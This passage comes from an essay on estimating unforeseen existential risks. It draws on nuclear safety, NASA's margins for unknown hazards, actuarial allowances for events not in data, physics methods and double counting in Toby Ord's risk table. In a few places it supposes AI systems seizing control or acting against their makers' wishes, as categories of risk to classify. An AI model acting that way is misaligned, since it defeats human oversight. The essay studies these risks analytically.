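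Engineers now call this problem completeness uncertainty. In draft guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed it alongside parameter uncertainty (whether the failure rates are right) and model uncertainty (whether the calculations describe the plant properly). The draft mentions two sources of completeness uncertainty, phenomena nobody has recognised and factors people have identified but have no agreed method for analysing. These correspond roughly to unforeseen and unlisted risks. As of August 2026, the Commission listed *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) as the latest version.

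American regulators deal with unrecognised phenomena mainly through safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection), rather than by adding a number for them. A containment building, for example, can hold in radioactive material regardless of what caused the core to melt.

The accident record does allow a number, though. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper funded by NASA, compared the 1975 estimate with what happened. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the study's estimate. (Fukushima counts once here, although it involved three core melts, because one event set them all off.)

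Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk, and they concede that some people would dispute even that. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the 1975 study had left out. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of about 1 in 15,000, close to the original estimate. The study may therefore have been about right on the accidents it included and wrong mainly because it omitted others.

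Three accidents are too few to establish the ratio of actual to estimated accident rates precisely. If 1 in 20,000 had been correct, the expected number of accidents worldwide by the end of 2012 would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. So the estimate was probably too low, but the true ratio could easily be two or eight. The study also described American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues think the ratio may have been as high as ten at first, because the first two accidents came within 4,000 reactor-years. Four seems the fairer figure, because ending the count soon after an accident makes any rate look high.

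Some claims about reactor safety are much bolder. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, mentions calculated failure rates as low as one per million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 15,000 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

NASA has the same difficulty with new spacecraft, which have to carry people before they have much of a flight record. Benjamin and colleagues wanted a margin that engineers could add to a calculated risk to cover "unknown and underappreciated" risks. Unknown risks are those nobody has identified, and underappreciated risks are those somebody has identified but the assessment leaves out or rates too low.

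Their most detailed example is the Space Shuttle. Estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight varied enormously over the years.

| Estimate made in | Basis | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Judgement plus more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Assessment of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar, but treating the parts separately | 1 in 234 |
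| 2003–2010 | Full assessments, after both fatal accidents | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA analysts later used the full model to calculate the actual risk at each launch, given everything they had learned since. For the first flight, in 1981, they put it at 1 in 12.

Benjamin and colleagues then used the same model to estimate what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. They replaced the probabilities connected with the two accidents with the much lower values in recent assessments, as if neither accident had happened. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up in 1986, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have found. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the assessed figure.

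Both accidents came from known risks. On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a rubber seal and ruptured the fuel tank. On Columbia, in 2003, a piece of the tank's insulating foam punctured the wing, and the orbiter broke up during reentry. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. Benjamin and colleagues believe that testing and mature technology had removed most of the truly unknown risks before the first launch. The factor of five therefore mainly measures how badly people misjudged known dangers, and an assessor of existential risk who used it to measure unforeseen danger would be misreading it.

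The hindsight figure may also be a little high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only about 12%. NASA may have been lucky, but analysts who know which parts failed may also overestimate how likely those failures were.

### Rockets, aircraft and army equipment

The Shuttle is one system, so Benjamin and colleagues also looked at launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. Across 19 rocket families, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches over the period. They also estimated how much of the early risk in several systems came from known causes.

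| System | Actual early risk as a multiple of known risk | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | About 1 | Developed from an older rocket, Thor, with its unreliable parts replaced |
| Atlas | About 3 | Moderately strong time pressure early in the Cold War |
| Army equipment | About 3 | Helicopters, missiles, navigation systems and radar |
| Space Shuttle | About 5 | Significant time pressure and new technology |
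| Hydro-mechanical devices | About 6 | Early data on how reliability grows with use |
| Molniya and Soyuz | About 10 | Extreme time pressure in the Soviet Union |

These ratios are rough. Most of the early rockets had no risk assessment, and different ways of calculating their initial failure rates give quite different answers. For the army equipment and the hydro-mechanical devices, Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology, rather than the discovery of hidden faults, accounted for a factor of two.

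The ranking of the systems is more convincing than the exact figures. Thor failed in five of its first ten launches, and the engineers who built Delta learned from those failures. The designers of Molniya and Soyuz had little time for such learning. Benjamin and colleagues list other conditions that make hidden risks worse, including complicated connections between parts, designs scaled up beyond past experience, rigid hierarchies and divided responsibility. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units and another entered data in imperial ones.

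NASA's budgets show a similar pattern. Adjusted for inflation, the Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate, and Apollo and the Hubble and James Webb telescopes each cost between 3 and 3.6 times theirs. Project managers routinely have to hold a reserve against such overruns, but traditionally they have not had to allow for accidents that the risk assessment missed. NASA's safety panel urged a "healthy margin" for such accidents in its 2014 report.

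### Setting the margin and reducing it

The second volume of the *NASA System Safety Handbook*, by Dezfuli, Benjamin and Everett, describes a method for estimating the risk from unlisted hazards. An engineer calculates the known risk, then adds a margin equal to that risk multiplied by a number that depends on how the organisation built the system.

| Conditions | Margin as a multiple of the known risk |
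|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| New system with little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, and no significantly new technology | About 1 |
| New technology under moderate time pressure, or under heavy pressure in an organisation that still puts safety first | About 2 |
| New technology under heavy pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
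| New technology under extreme pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 |

Suppose the highest acceptable chance of losing a crew is 1 in 100, and unlisted hazards add four times the risk calculated from known ones. The total risk is then five times the calculated risk, so engineers have to design a vehicle with a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500.

The margin is a multiple of the known risk because measures that reduce known risks often reduce hidden ones too. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began scanning each shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the scan could also reveal holes made by tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues admit that the argument fails for narrow measures, such as a better seal, which protects only against leaks at the seal.

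The margin shrinks as flights accumulate. In all four programmes plotted, the total risk halved after about 40 flights while hidden risks made up most of it, because engineers removed each fault soon after it caused a failure. If the known risk stayed the same, the example above would develop as follows.

| Flights completed | Known risk | Margin for hidden risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
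| 40 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 80 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Experience does not always make a system safer, because engineers can introduce new hazards when they change it. Partway through the Shuttle programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, a change that seemed to have little to do with safety. More debris began to strike the orbiter, and the chance of losing a crew rose by about 80%.

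### How insurers allow for events not in data

Insurers must set aside enough money for the claims they still expect to pay. Many project the amount from past claims, which leaves out any event that has not happened yet. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, the amount should be the "probability-weighted average of future cash-flows". This average covers all possible outcomes, so it has to include ones that nobody has seen.

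Actuaries call the missing outcomes "events not in data". An older name was "binary events", but the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority rejected it in *Solvency II* (2014) because an event can be missing from the data without being rare or extreme. The regulator also told insurers that a simple percentage uplift is inadequate unless they can justify it, and that if they delete unusual claims from the data, they must normally allow for similar claims in future.

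Justifying a percentage is hard. Dreksler and other actuaries report in *Solvency II technical provisions for general insurers* that their profession disagrees about how, and even whether, to make the allowance. They describe three approaches that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, suggested in 2011.

One method is to extrapolate from past surprises. An insurer counts those of the past 30 or 40 years, such as asbestos, tainted blood products and silicone implants, and measures how much each added to reserves. If there were three in 30 years and each cost 20% of average reserves, the expected cost is 2% of reserves per year. Ord's argument from past oversights also starts from history, but insurers know both the number of surprises and what each one cost.

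Another approach is to list possible events and give each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's examples included nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame, retrospective changes in the law and a tsunami hitting Florida. Lloyd's admitted that assigning realistic probabilities would be almost impossible, and that no list could cover every outcome.

Lloyd's encouraged insurers to use a third approach, which treats the claims record as the lower part of a complete curve. The actuary chooses a curve, decides how much of it the record covers, and calculates how much the missing part would raise the average.

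### The truncated curve

Suppose total claims follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithm follows a bell curve with spread σ (sigma). Most outcomes are moderate, but a few are very large. Suppose also that past claims include only outcomes below the 99.5th percentile, so anything worse than a 1-in-200 event is missing.

Krvavych (2015), in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*, gives the formula for the mean of a lognormal curve with its top cut off:

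mean of the visible part = true mean × Φ(*z* − σ) ÷ *p*

Here *p* is the share of outcomes that the record covers, or 0.995. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*, and *z* is the point where that probability equals *p*, or 2.576. To recover the true mean, the actuary must raise the visible mean by

uplift = *p* ÷ Φ(*z* − σ) − 1

If σ is 0.5, Φ(2.076) is 0.981, and 0.995 ÷ 0.981 is 1.014, an uplift of about 1.4%. If σ is 1, Φ(1.576) is 0.9425 and the uplift is about 5.6%. At a σ of 2, the uplift would be about 39%. An insurer whose past claims point to £100 million would therefore hold £101.4 million if σ is 0.5 and £105.6 million if σ is 1. The same 0.5% of outcomes is missing in both cases, but it accounts for 1.9% of the expected cost when σ is 0.5 and 5.8% when σ is 1.

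The cut-off matters just as much, and the actuary has to guess it. For claims whose observed standard deviation is half their mean, Krvavych calculated a lognormal uplift of 2.6% if the record covers 99% of outcomes and 11.1% if it covers 95%. With a gamma curve, which has a thinner tail, the uplifts are 2.0% and 8.8%. Two competent actuaries with the same claims record could therefore reach uplifts more than fivefold apart by assuming different curves and cut-offs.

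Claims also vary more than they appear to in the record, because the largest ones are missing. In the lognormal example with 95% coverage, the observed standard deviation is 50% of the mean, but the true figure is about 64%. An actuary who used the uncorrected figure would set the uplift too low.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes the missing events lie on the same curve as the recorded ones. This is reasonable for storms, because smaller storms are evidence about ones worse than any on record. It is much less reasonable for a new kind of claim. Fire and accident claims from the 1930s held no information about what asbestos would cost, however carefully an actuary fitted a curve to them. A new liability with a 1% chance of costing £1 billion adds £10 million to the expected cost whether σ is 0.5 or 1, and the formula cannot account for it. Krvavych's more general method, which also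 uses how lopsided the claims are, has the same limitation because it still works from a single curve.

The truncated curve therefore gives a number for larger versions of familiar losses. An assessor could also use it for wars or pandemics worse than any on record, but those are listed risks and do not belong in the residual category.

Dreksler and colleagues propose defining the allowance as whatever amount brings the existing estimate to the true average. Under this definition, an insurer that has already been cautious elsewhere needs a smaller allowance, since adding the full amount would count the same danger twice. The allowance can also be negative, because insurers can have unexpected good luck, such as a favourable court ruling.

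### Catastrophe models and the missing tsunami

In March 2011, the month Lloyd's updated its guidance, a huge earthquake struck off Tōhoku, Japan. Insurers had good commercial models of Japanese earthquakes, but Latchman (2014), writing for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, notes that none of the widely available ones included damage from the tsunami that followed. Later that year Thailand flooded, and no commercial model of Thai floods existed.

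These losses led the industry to pay more attention to what it calls non-modelled risk. In 2014, the Association of British Insurers published a guide, with help from AIR, encouraging companies to identify such risks explicitly (Carrier Management, 2014). A later guide from the Lloyd's Market Association covers regions and perils that a model leaves out, as well as insured property missing from its data (Insurance Business, *LMA unveils new catastrophe modelling guide*). The Prudential Regulation Authority uses the tsunami as an example and expects a firm that buys an earthquake model to cover related hazards too.

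The British insurers' guide treats non-modelled risk separately from doubt about the accuracy of a model's output, according to Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies*. The distinction is worth copying because widening the range around an earthquake estimate does not account for a tsunami that the model omits. Similarly, a factor-of-three range around Ord's pandemic figure does not cover a danger missing from his table.

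But tsunamis have struck Japan throughout its history, so a geologist could have added this one to the list. The guides mostly explain how to find such omissions, and are less useful for hazards that no specialist knows about.

### Unknown unknowns in physics

Physicists can also look for what they may have missed by comparing measurements. If several teams measure the same quantity by different methods and their results differ by more than the stated errors allow, at least one team has overlooked something. Hatfield tested two methods that use such disagreement to widen the final range.

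William Press proposed the first method in 1996. It treats each measurement as either right or completely wrong, and estimates the chance of being right from how well the measurements agree. If one is wrong, the analyst ignores it and falls back on what seemed plausible beforehand. José Luis Bernal and John Peacock proposed the second method in 2018. It assumes that every measurement contains some information but may be off by an unknown amount and may have the wrong margin of error.

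In one of Hatfield's examples, two experiments and a set of astronomical observations have tested the predicted rate at which colliding particles of light turn into matter, and their results conflict. Combining them in the usual way gives a 90% range of about 2 to 11% below the prediction, which would suggest new physics. Press's method gives a range of about 0.25 to nearly 5 times the predicted rate, and Bernal and Peacock's gives 0.4 to 2.5 times. Both ranges include the predicted rate, so the combined results no longer suggest new physics.

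Hatfield also considered how much energy a laser would have to deliver to achieve fusion ignition, where the reaction releases more energy than the laser puts in. Scientists had been too optimistic about earlier lasers, including the National Ignition Facility in California, which delivers about 2 megajoules. Hatfield took an illustrative new estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1, and assumed beforehand only that the energy required was between 2 and 100 megajoules.

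A simplified version shows how Press's method works. If the estimate is certainly sound, there is almost no chance that ignition needs more than 20 megajoules. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the estimate is worthless. The analyst then falls back on the wide range, which gives a 41% chance of needing more than 20. The overall chance is 0.2 × 41%, or about 8%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the physicists missed something. Hatfield's full calculations gave these 90% ranges:

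| Method | Energy needed for ignition (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 9 to 12 |
| Press | 7 to 33 |
| Bernal and Peacock | 4 to 73 |

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility reached ignition with its existing laser at about 2 megajoules, which is below all three ranges. The result does not refute either method, because the 10 megajoules was a made-up input, but it shows that an allowance for the unknown can still be too small. It also shows that surprises can be favorable, as the actuaries said.

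Across the examples, the two methods typically doubled the central uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates of those extreme probabilities usually differed by about a factor of ten. Hatfield finds this reassuring, given how hard it is to estimate very small probabilities, but it is less reassuring for a reader who wants to know whether an existential risk is 0.3% or 3%.

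In his last example, from November 2020, Hatfield applied the methods to four forecasts of daily Covid-19 deaths in the UK, whose central estimates for the peak ranged from 1,700 to 4,100. The resulting wider ranges allowed for something worse that none of the models described, and within weeks scientists had identified a faster-spreading variant. Deaths peaked at about 1,400 a day, but England had gone into lockdown, so nobody can tell which range would have been right without it.

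### What existential risk assessors cannot copy

NASA's method does not justify applying its multiple to Ord's table. The risks in the table other than unforeseen ones add up to about 16%, and adding a margin of four times that would bring the total to 78%, which few people would accept. Benjamin and colleagues apply their multiples only to a full assessment whose known risks are consistent with the record of similar systems. They warn against using them where the analyst has deliberately left out important dangers. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is an overall judgement that may already allow for ways of failing that he could not name, so multiplying it could count that allowance twice.

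The multiples also come from repeated trials. Engineers know that hidden risks mattered in new rockets because they have thousands of launches to count, and even the reactor record includes three meltdowns. Existential risk assessors have no catastrophes to count, so they cannot tell whether past assessments were too low, as NASA's were, or too high.

NASA can also judge a new rocket by older ones. Delta warranted a small margin because it closely resembled Thor. A superintelligent AI or a mirror bacterium has no such predecessor. Each new kind of technology is more like a first launch than the 126th flight of a familiar rocket. Hatfield's methods also need comparable evidence, either independent measurements or a record of how often earlier predictions were right. Forecasts of human extinction are a poor substitute for independent measurements when the forecasters have read the same books.

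Finally, NASA's margin shrinks because failures reveal faults and engineers survive to fix them. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the Shuttle and cut the risk by about 40%. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do the same. Smaller accidents can provide some of this feedback. An escaped pathogen that kills a hundred people may expose a weakness in laboratories before a deadlier pathogen escapes. This helps only with dangers that cause small disasters before large ones, and no one can know how many unforeseen dangers are like that.

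## Are unforeseen risks counted twice?

A separate line for unforeseen risks corrects a total only if those risks are not already included in other lines. Ord's table is a good example to check for double counting because it has a line for unforeseen risks, ten other lines that might overlap with it, and a stated total.

### Adding up Ord's table

Ord's eleven estimates add up to 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3, but he gives the total as 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Simple addition would be right if no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same century. If they could, and the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

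0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 0.822

These are the chances of escaping AI, the two 1 in 30 risks, the "other" risks, the three 1 in 1,000 risks and the two 1 in 10,000 risks. Asteroids and stellar explosions are too unlikely to change the result. The total risk is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6.

The risks are probably not independent, since if humanity handles AI carelessly, it is likely to be careless with pathogens too. In an invented example, humanity is equally likely to be careless, which doubles every risk in Ord's table, or careful, which reduces them all to zero. Each risk still averages Ord's figure, but the total risk falls to 16.8% because the risks are concentrated in the careless case and would coincide more often.

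| How the risks combine | Total | Total without the unforeseen line |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same century | 19.0% | 15.7% |
| Independent | 17.8% | 15.0% |
| Careless or careful world | 16.8% | 14.4% |

Scott Ferson and colleagues, in a report for Sandia National Laboratories, review methods for assessors who don't know how their variables depend on each other. Without this knowledge, Ord's separate estimates are compatible with any total from 10% to 19.0%. The total would be 10% if the other catastrophes could happen only in futures where AI would cause one anyway.

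Rounding in the individual estimates could also explain the difference. If Ord's unrounded figures were 9% for AI and 3% for each risk he puts at 1 in 30, the total would be 16.4%, assuming the risks are independent.

The stated total is therefore not evidence of double counting, but it is too coarse to rule it out. Adding up every line except the unforeseen one gives 15.7%, which also rounds to 1 in 6. If the risks are independent, the 1 in 6 is exact, and the whole remaining difference between the combined risks and the stated total comes from dangers that the unforeseen line shares with others, that line should be about 1.9%, which is still more than half of Ord's 3.3%.

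*Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people can compare risks by how much each adds to the total. On this measure, unforeseen risks add 2.8 percentage points if the risks are independent, because in some futures another catastrophe would have happened anyway. All these differences are small next to Ord's factor-of-three uncertainty about AI alone, from about 3% to 30%.

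### Which line does a catastrophe belong on?

We can't tell from arithmetic whether two lines cover the same danger, so we have to look at what Ord meant by them. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an existential catastrophe happens when humanity passes the point of no return, even if people die much later. For an asteroid, that might be the last day on which a deflection mission or food stockpiling could still have worked. On this definition, humanity can suffer only one existential catastrophe, and its cause is whatever took humanity past that point, though some causes could still fit on more than one line.

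The two residual lines are the easiest to confuse. In the interview, Wiblin, who had studied the book closely, first called the 1 in 30 figure the risk from "other" causes and then called it the unknown unknowns. Ord's "other" line includes radical scientific experiments. If a future particle accelerator destroyed the Earth through a process that no physicist had described, the experiment would be on the list but the process would be unforeseen.

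A sensible rule is to classify risks by activity, which puts this disaster under "other". Anyone estimating the risk from radical experiments has to consider unknown processes, since they are much of the reason to worry about such experiments. The unforeseen line would then cover only dangers from activities and technologies that have no line of their own. The overlap can't exceed 2%, the size of the smaller line. Even if the unforeseen line already covered everything under "other", deleting the "other" line would leave an independent total of 16.2%, still about 1 in 6.

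New pathogens could be counted both as unforeseen risks and as engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics covers researchers who make diseases more dangerous in order to study them, military programmes, and terrorists or cults that want to kill everyone. If one of these groups made a virus in 2070 by a method that no biologist has yet imagined, the result would still be an engineered pandemic. The simplest rule is to count any artificial disease that spreads from person to person as an engineered pandemic, however people made it. An artificial organism that did its damage in some other way would go under "other" if somebody had described the danger, and under unforeseen risks if nobody had.

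Here the two estimates are the same size, so the possible overlap is larger. The amount depends on whether Ord had in mind today's biology or biology throughout the century. He said he did not expect a catastrophe from engineered pandemics next year and that the danger would come as the technology matured. His pandemic estimate therefore probably includes methods that do not exist yet, and an assessor who uses it should not count those methods again in the residual category.

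AI-designed weapons raise a similar problem. In 2045, for example, an obedient AI might design a weapon of a kind nobody has described, and a government might use it to destroy civilisation. It seems better to classify this catastrophe by who chose to use the weapon than by who invented it. If AI does most of the world's research by then, classifying by inventor would move nearly every new danger to the AI line and leave the unforeseen line almost empty. Classifying by user would put the catastrophe under unaligned AI only if an AI system used the weapon against its makers' wishes. If people used it, the catastrophe would go on the line for that kind of weapon, or under unforeseen risks if there is no such line.

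Aird has asked what Ord's "unaligned AI" includes. Ord's book focuses on an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, and it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate covers these. In the interview, Ord roughly split the figure into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. The second part seems broad enough to cover a slow slide as well as a sudden takeover, but it is still unclear whether the estimate includes a dictatorship run with obedient AI, in which some humans are still in charge.

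That dictatorship might also belong under "other", where Ord puts dystopian scenarios. Unaligned AI could lead to a dystopia too. Ord said that even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, and a commenter on *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* points out that his 1 in 10 includes forms of "lock-in" that people survive. An assessor could separate the two lines by who is in control at the end, putting the catastrophe under AI if AI systems are and under dystopias if a human ruler is. Other rules would work, provided the assessor applies the same one to both lines.

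Some causes should not have their own line in a table of risks, because other lines already include their effects. Ord estimates that great-power war effectively poses more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. Nuclear war accounts for only 0.1% in his table, so at least nine tenths of the risk from great-power war must come through other lines, such as engineered pandemics, AI and weapons nobody has thought of. Adding a line for great-power war would count all of this risk again.

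Combinations of events are harder to assign to a single line. *Compound existential risk* defines such a risk as one that arises from two or more distinct events, and gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. Two planes collided on a runway at an airport congested with flights rerouted after a terrorist attack on another airport. Similarly, climate change might weaken governments, and a war might then destroy civilisation. Ord's definition would assign this catastrophe to the war if humanity could have recovered from the climate damage alone. But preventing the climate change might have prevented the war too. The lines can therefore add up correctly and still be a poor guide to how much risk people would remove by dealing with one cause.

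### Do broad categories leave anything out?

If the named categories are broad enough, they might cover nearly everything, and most of the residual category would be double counting. Wiblin suggested something like this when he matched Ord's categories to computing, the life sciences and physics and asked what was left. Koehler jokingly proposed "killer philosophy", and Wiblin agreed that there might be some terrible idea. Still, an ideology that permanently captured a world government would be an existential catastrophe, and it would not come from any of those three fields.

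Stefan Schubert made a more careful version of the argument in a comment on Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020). He wrote that some of Ord's categories are fairly broad, so perhaps few risks fall outside them, but that there could still be unknown risks within them, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. This qualification matters because assessors still have to allow for unknown risks in their estimates, even when those risks fall within a listed category.

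Suppose that 1 percentage point of Ord's 3.3% for unforeseen risks comes from biological dangers other than pandemics. An assessor who widens the pandemic category to cover all biological risks should raise its estimate from 3.3% to 4.3% and lower the unforeseen estimate to 2.3%, which hardly changes the total. If the assessor only lowers the unforeseen estimate, the table omits 1 percentage point of risk.

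If the imaginary scientists of 1930 had listed physics, chemistry and the life sciences as broad headings, these would have covered nuclear weapons, ozone loss and engineered viruses. AI would have had no obvious place, because there were no electronic computers. The scientists would also have had to give each heading a probability. If they knew of no way for physics to destroy civilisation, they might well have put its probability near zero, and listing it would not have helped.

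A finer set of categories might make the estimates easier. Dickens tried to build a taxonomy of every plausible existential risk, which could have shown whether the known risks include them all. He gave up after about a dozen categories, including extinction through molecules that disable the machinery of cells and through a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce. He saw that there were many more categories at this level of detail, but they were still too general for him to explain where the risks would come from or estimate their probabilities. He thought a proper taxonomy would probably be too large to be practical.

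One person's failed attempt is weak evidence that nobody could succeed. A complete list is easy to make if the categories are as vague as "AI" and "everything else", but it is hard to make one that is also specific enough to estimate. Sorting risks by field of science doesn't solve this, as Dickens's second category shows. People might stop wanting children because of a drug, a virus, an addictive entertainment or a new ideology, so a single outcome could go under several fields or none. Broad categories are a good reason to check what the named estimates include before adding a large residual, but they do not show that the residual should be small.

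### Allowing for flawed arguments

Assessors can also allow for the unknown inside an estimate instead of on a separate line. The paper that Pamlin and Armstrong cited on expert error, *Probing the Improbable* by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), gives a formula for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the experts' argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

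The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

In the paper's example, a report's risk estimate is one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and the risk if it is flawed are both 1 in 1,000, so the second term, their product, is one in a million. Here is how the same allowance changes other estimates.

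| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

The allowance for error matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. Almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher, so doubt about the calculation raises the estimate. Doubt about an estimate such as 10% could just as easily lower it. Ord's figure for stellar explosions, one in a billion, is small enough for the formula to cast doubt on it, unless it already includes an allowance for error.

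A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of a disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. Not every mistake would mean the collider was dangerous, but even a small chance of one that did could exceed the calculated risk.

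To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts: the theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculations. If T, M and C mean that these parts are sound, and mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

With invented probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has a 98.8% chance of being sound. A failure of theory is the closest of the three to an unforeseen risk. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have corrected the figure by checking his arithmetic, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was adding heat.

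A separate estimate for unforeseen risks may count the same doubt twice, depending on what X means. If X is the destruction of the Earth by a particular accelerator, much of the corrected probability of one in a million comes from processes that physicists have not considered. An assessor who also includes those processes under unforeseen risks counts them twice. The error would be negligible here, because one in a million is about 1/33,000 of Ord's 1 in 30.

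It is much larger when X means any existential catastrophe and A means the list of causes is complete. Suppose an assessor's listed risks come to 15%. The assessor is 80% sure that the list is complete and would put the total at 30% if it were not. The formula gives 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30%, or 18%. The extra 3 points already account for missing dangers, so adding Ord's 1 in 30 as an independent risk would raise the total to 20.7% and count the same gaps in the list twice.

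The assessor could keep both allowances if the first covered something else, such as the possibility that known arguments understate the risk from AI. The assessor can check by supposing that scientists discover a new danger tomorrow and asking which figures already included an allowance for it. If two did, the assessor should lower one of them.

Doubt about an allowance moves the estimate back towards the original figure, so there is no need to keep adding allowances in case the last one is wrong. Ord and colleagues make this point by applying their method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their argument fails and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the average is about one in ten million.

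### Dangers that nobody counts

A risk can also go uncounted if every assessor assumes it belongs on someone else's list. A pandemic specialist might leave out mirror bacteria because they could do most of their harm through soil and crops, and an ecologist might leave them out because they are a matter for biosecurity. Someone estimating unforeseen risks would leave them out because chemists described them in 1992. Each decision is reasonable, but the combined estimate then includes no risk from mirror bacteria.

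Taken literally, the labels in Ord's table leave a gap of this kind. His "other" line covers five dangers, and his unforeseen line covers dangers nobody has described. A danger that somebody has described but is not among the five, such as the fatally addictive computer games in the Global Challenges report, has no line unless it fits one of the named risks. Ord may have intended one of the residual lines to cover such dangers, but an assessor who borrows his categories has to decide where they belong.

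Two reports could similarly both leave out AI-enabled dictatorship. Carlsmith set it aside because his subject was misaligned AI, and someone writing about political dystopias might leave it to AI specialists. If it has a 1% chance, the reports' combined total will be about 1 percentage point too high if both include it and about 1 point too low if neither does. The omission is harder to notice, because a reader comparing the reports can find a risk that is in both but may never think of one that is in neither.

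An assessor can avoid both mistakes by defining the residual category as everything the other lines do not cover, whether or not anybody has described it. In Ord's case, this would mean merging "unforeseen" and "other" into one line of about 5.3%, subtracting any overlap, and adding something for described dangers that neither line includes. The assessor would also have to say where each named line ends. But people tend to give a broad category less probability than its parts combined, so it would be safer to estimate the parts separately before merging them.

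## Are the numbers arbitrary or impossible to test?

Assigning each danger to a single line prevents double counting, but someone still has to choose the figure for unforeseen dangers. Critics object that no evidence bears on a danger nobody has described, that informed people give wildly different answers, that nothing that happens in a lifetime could prove an answer wrong, and that a figure like 1 in 30 makes a guess look like knowledge.

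### Evidence about dangers nobody has described

*Can big government fend off human extinction* (2020), a review of Ord's *The Precipice* from the American free-market group Washington Legal Foundation, calls the odds of a totally unforeseen catastrophe "by definition unknowable" and the 1 in 6 total that includes them "not even wrong". The reviewer accepts Ord's treatment of natural risks, since asteroids have struck before and astronomers can track them.

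Humanity's long survival limits how high natural risk can be, including the risk from natural dangers nobody has described. Evidence can therefore bear on a danger that no one can identify, so unforeseen risks are not untestable by definition. But there is no such survival record for new technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or by deducing it from a reliable theory. Extinction by AI has neither a set of similar cases (a reference class) nor such a theory, so they consider every estimate of it a personal judgement. They object to governments relying on these estimates, but not in principle to giving unique events a probability or to forecasting as an academic exercise. Their paper is about AI, but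 the problem is worse for unforeseen risks, because a forecaster does not even know what kind of event to compare them with.

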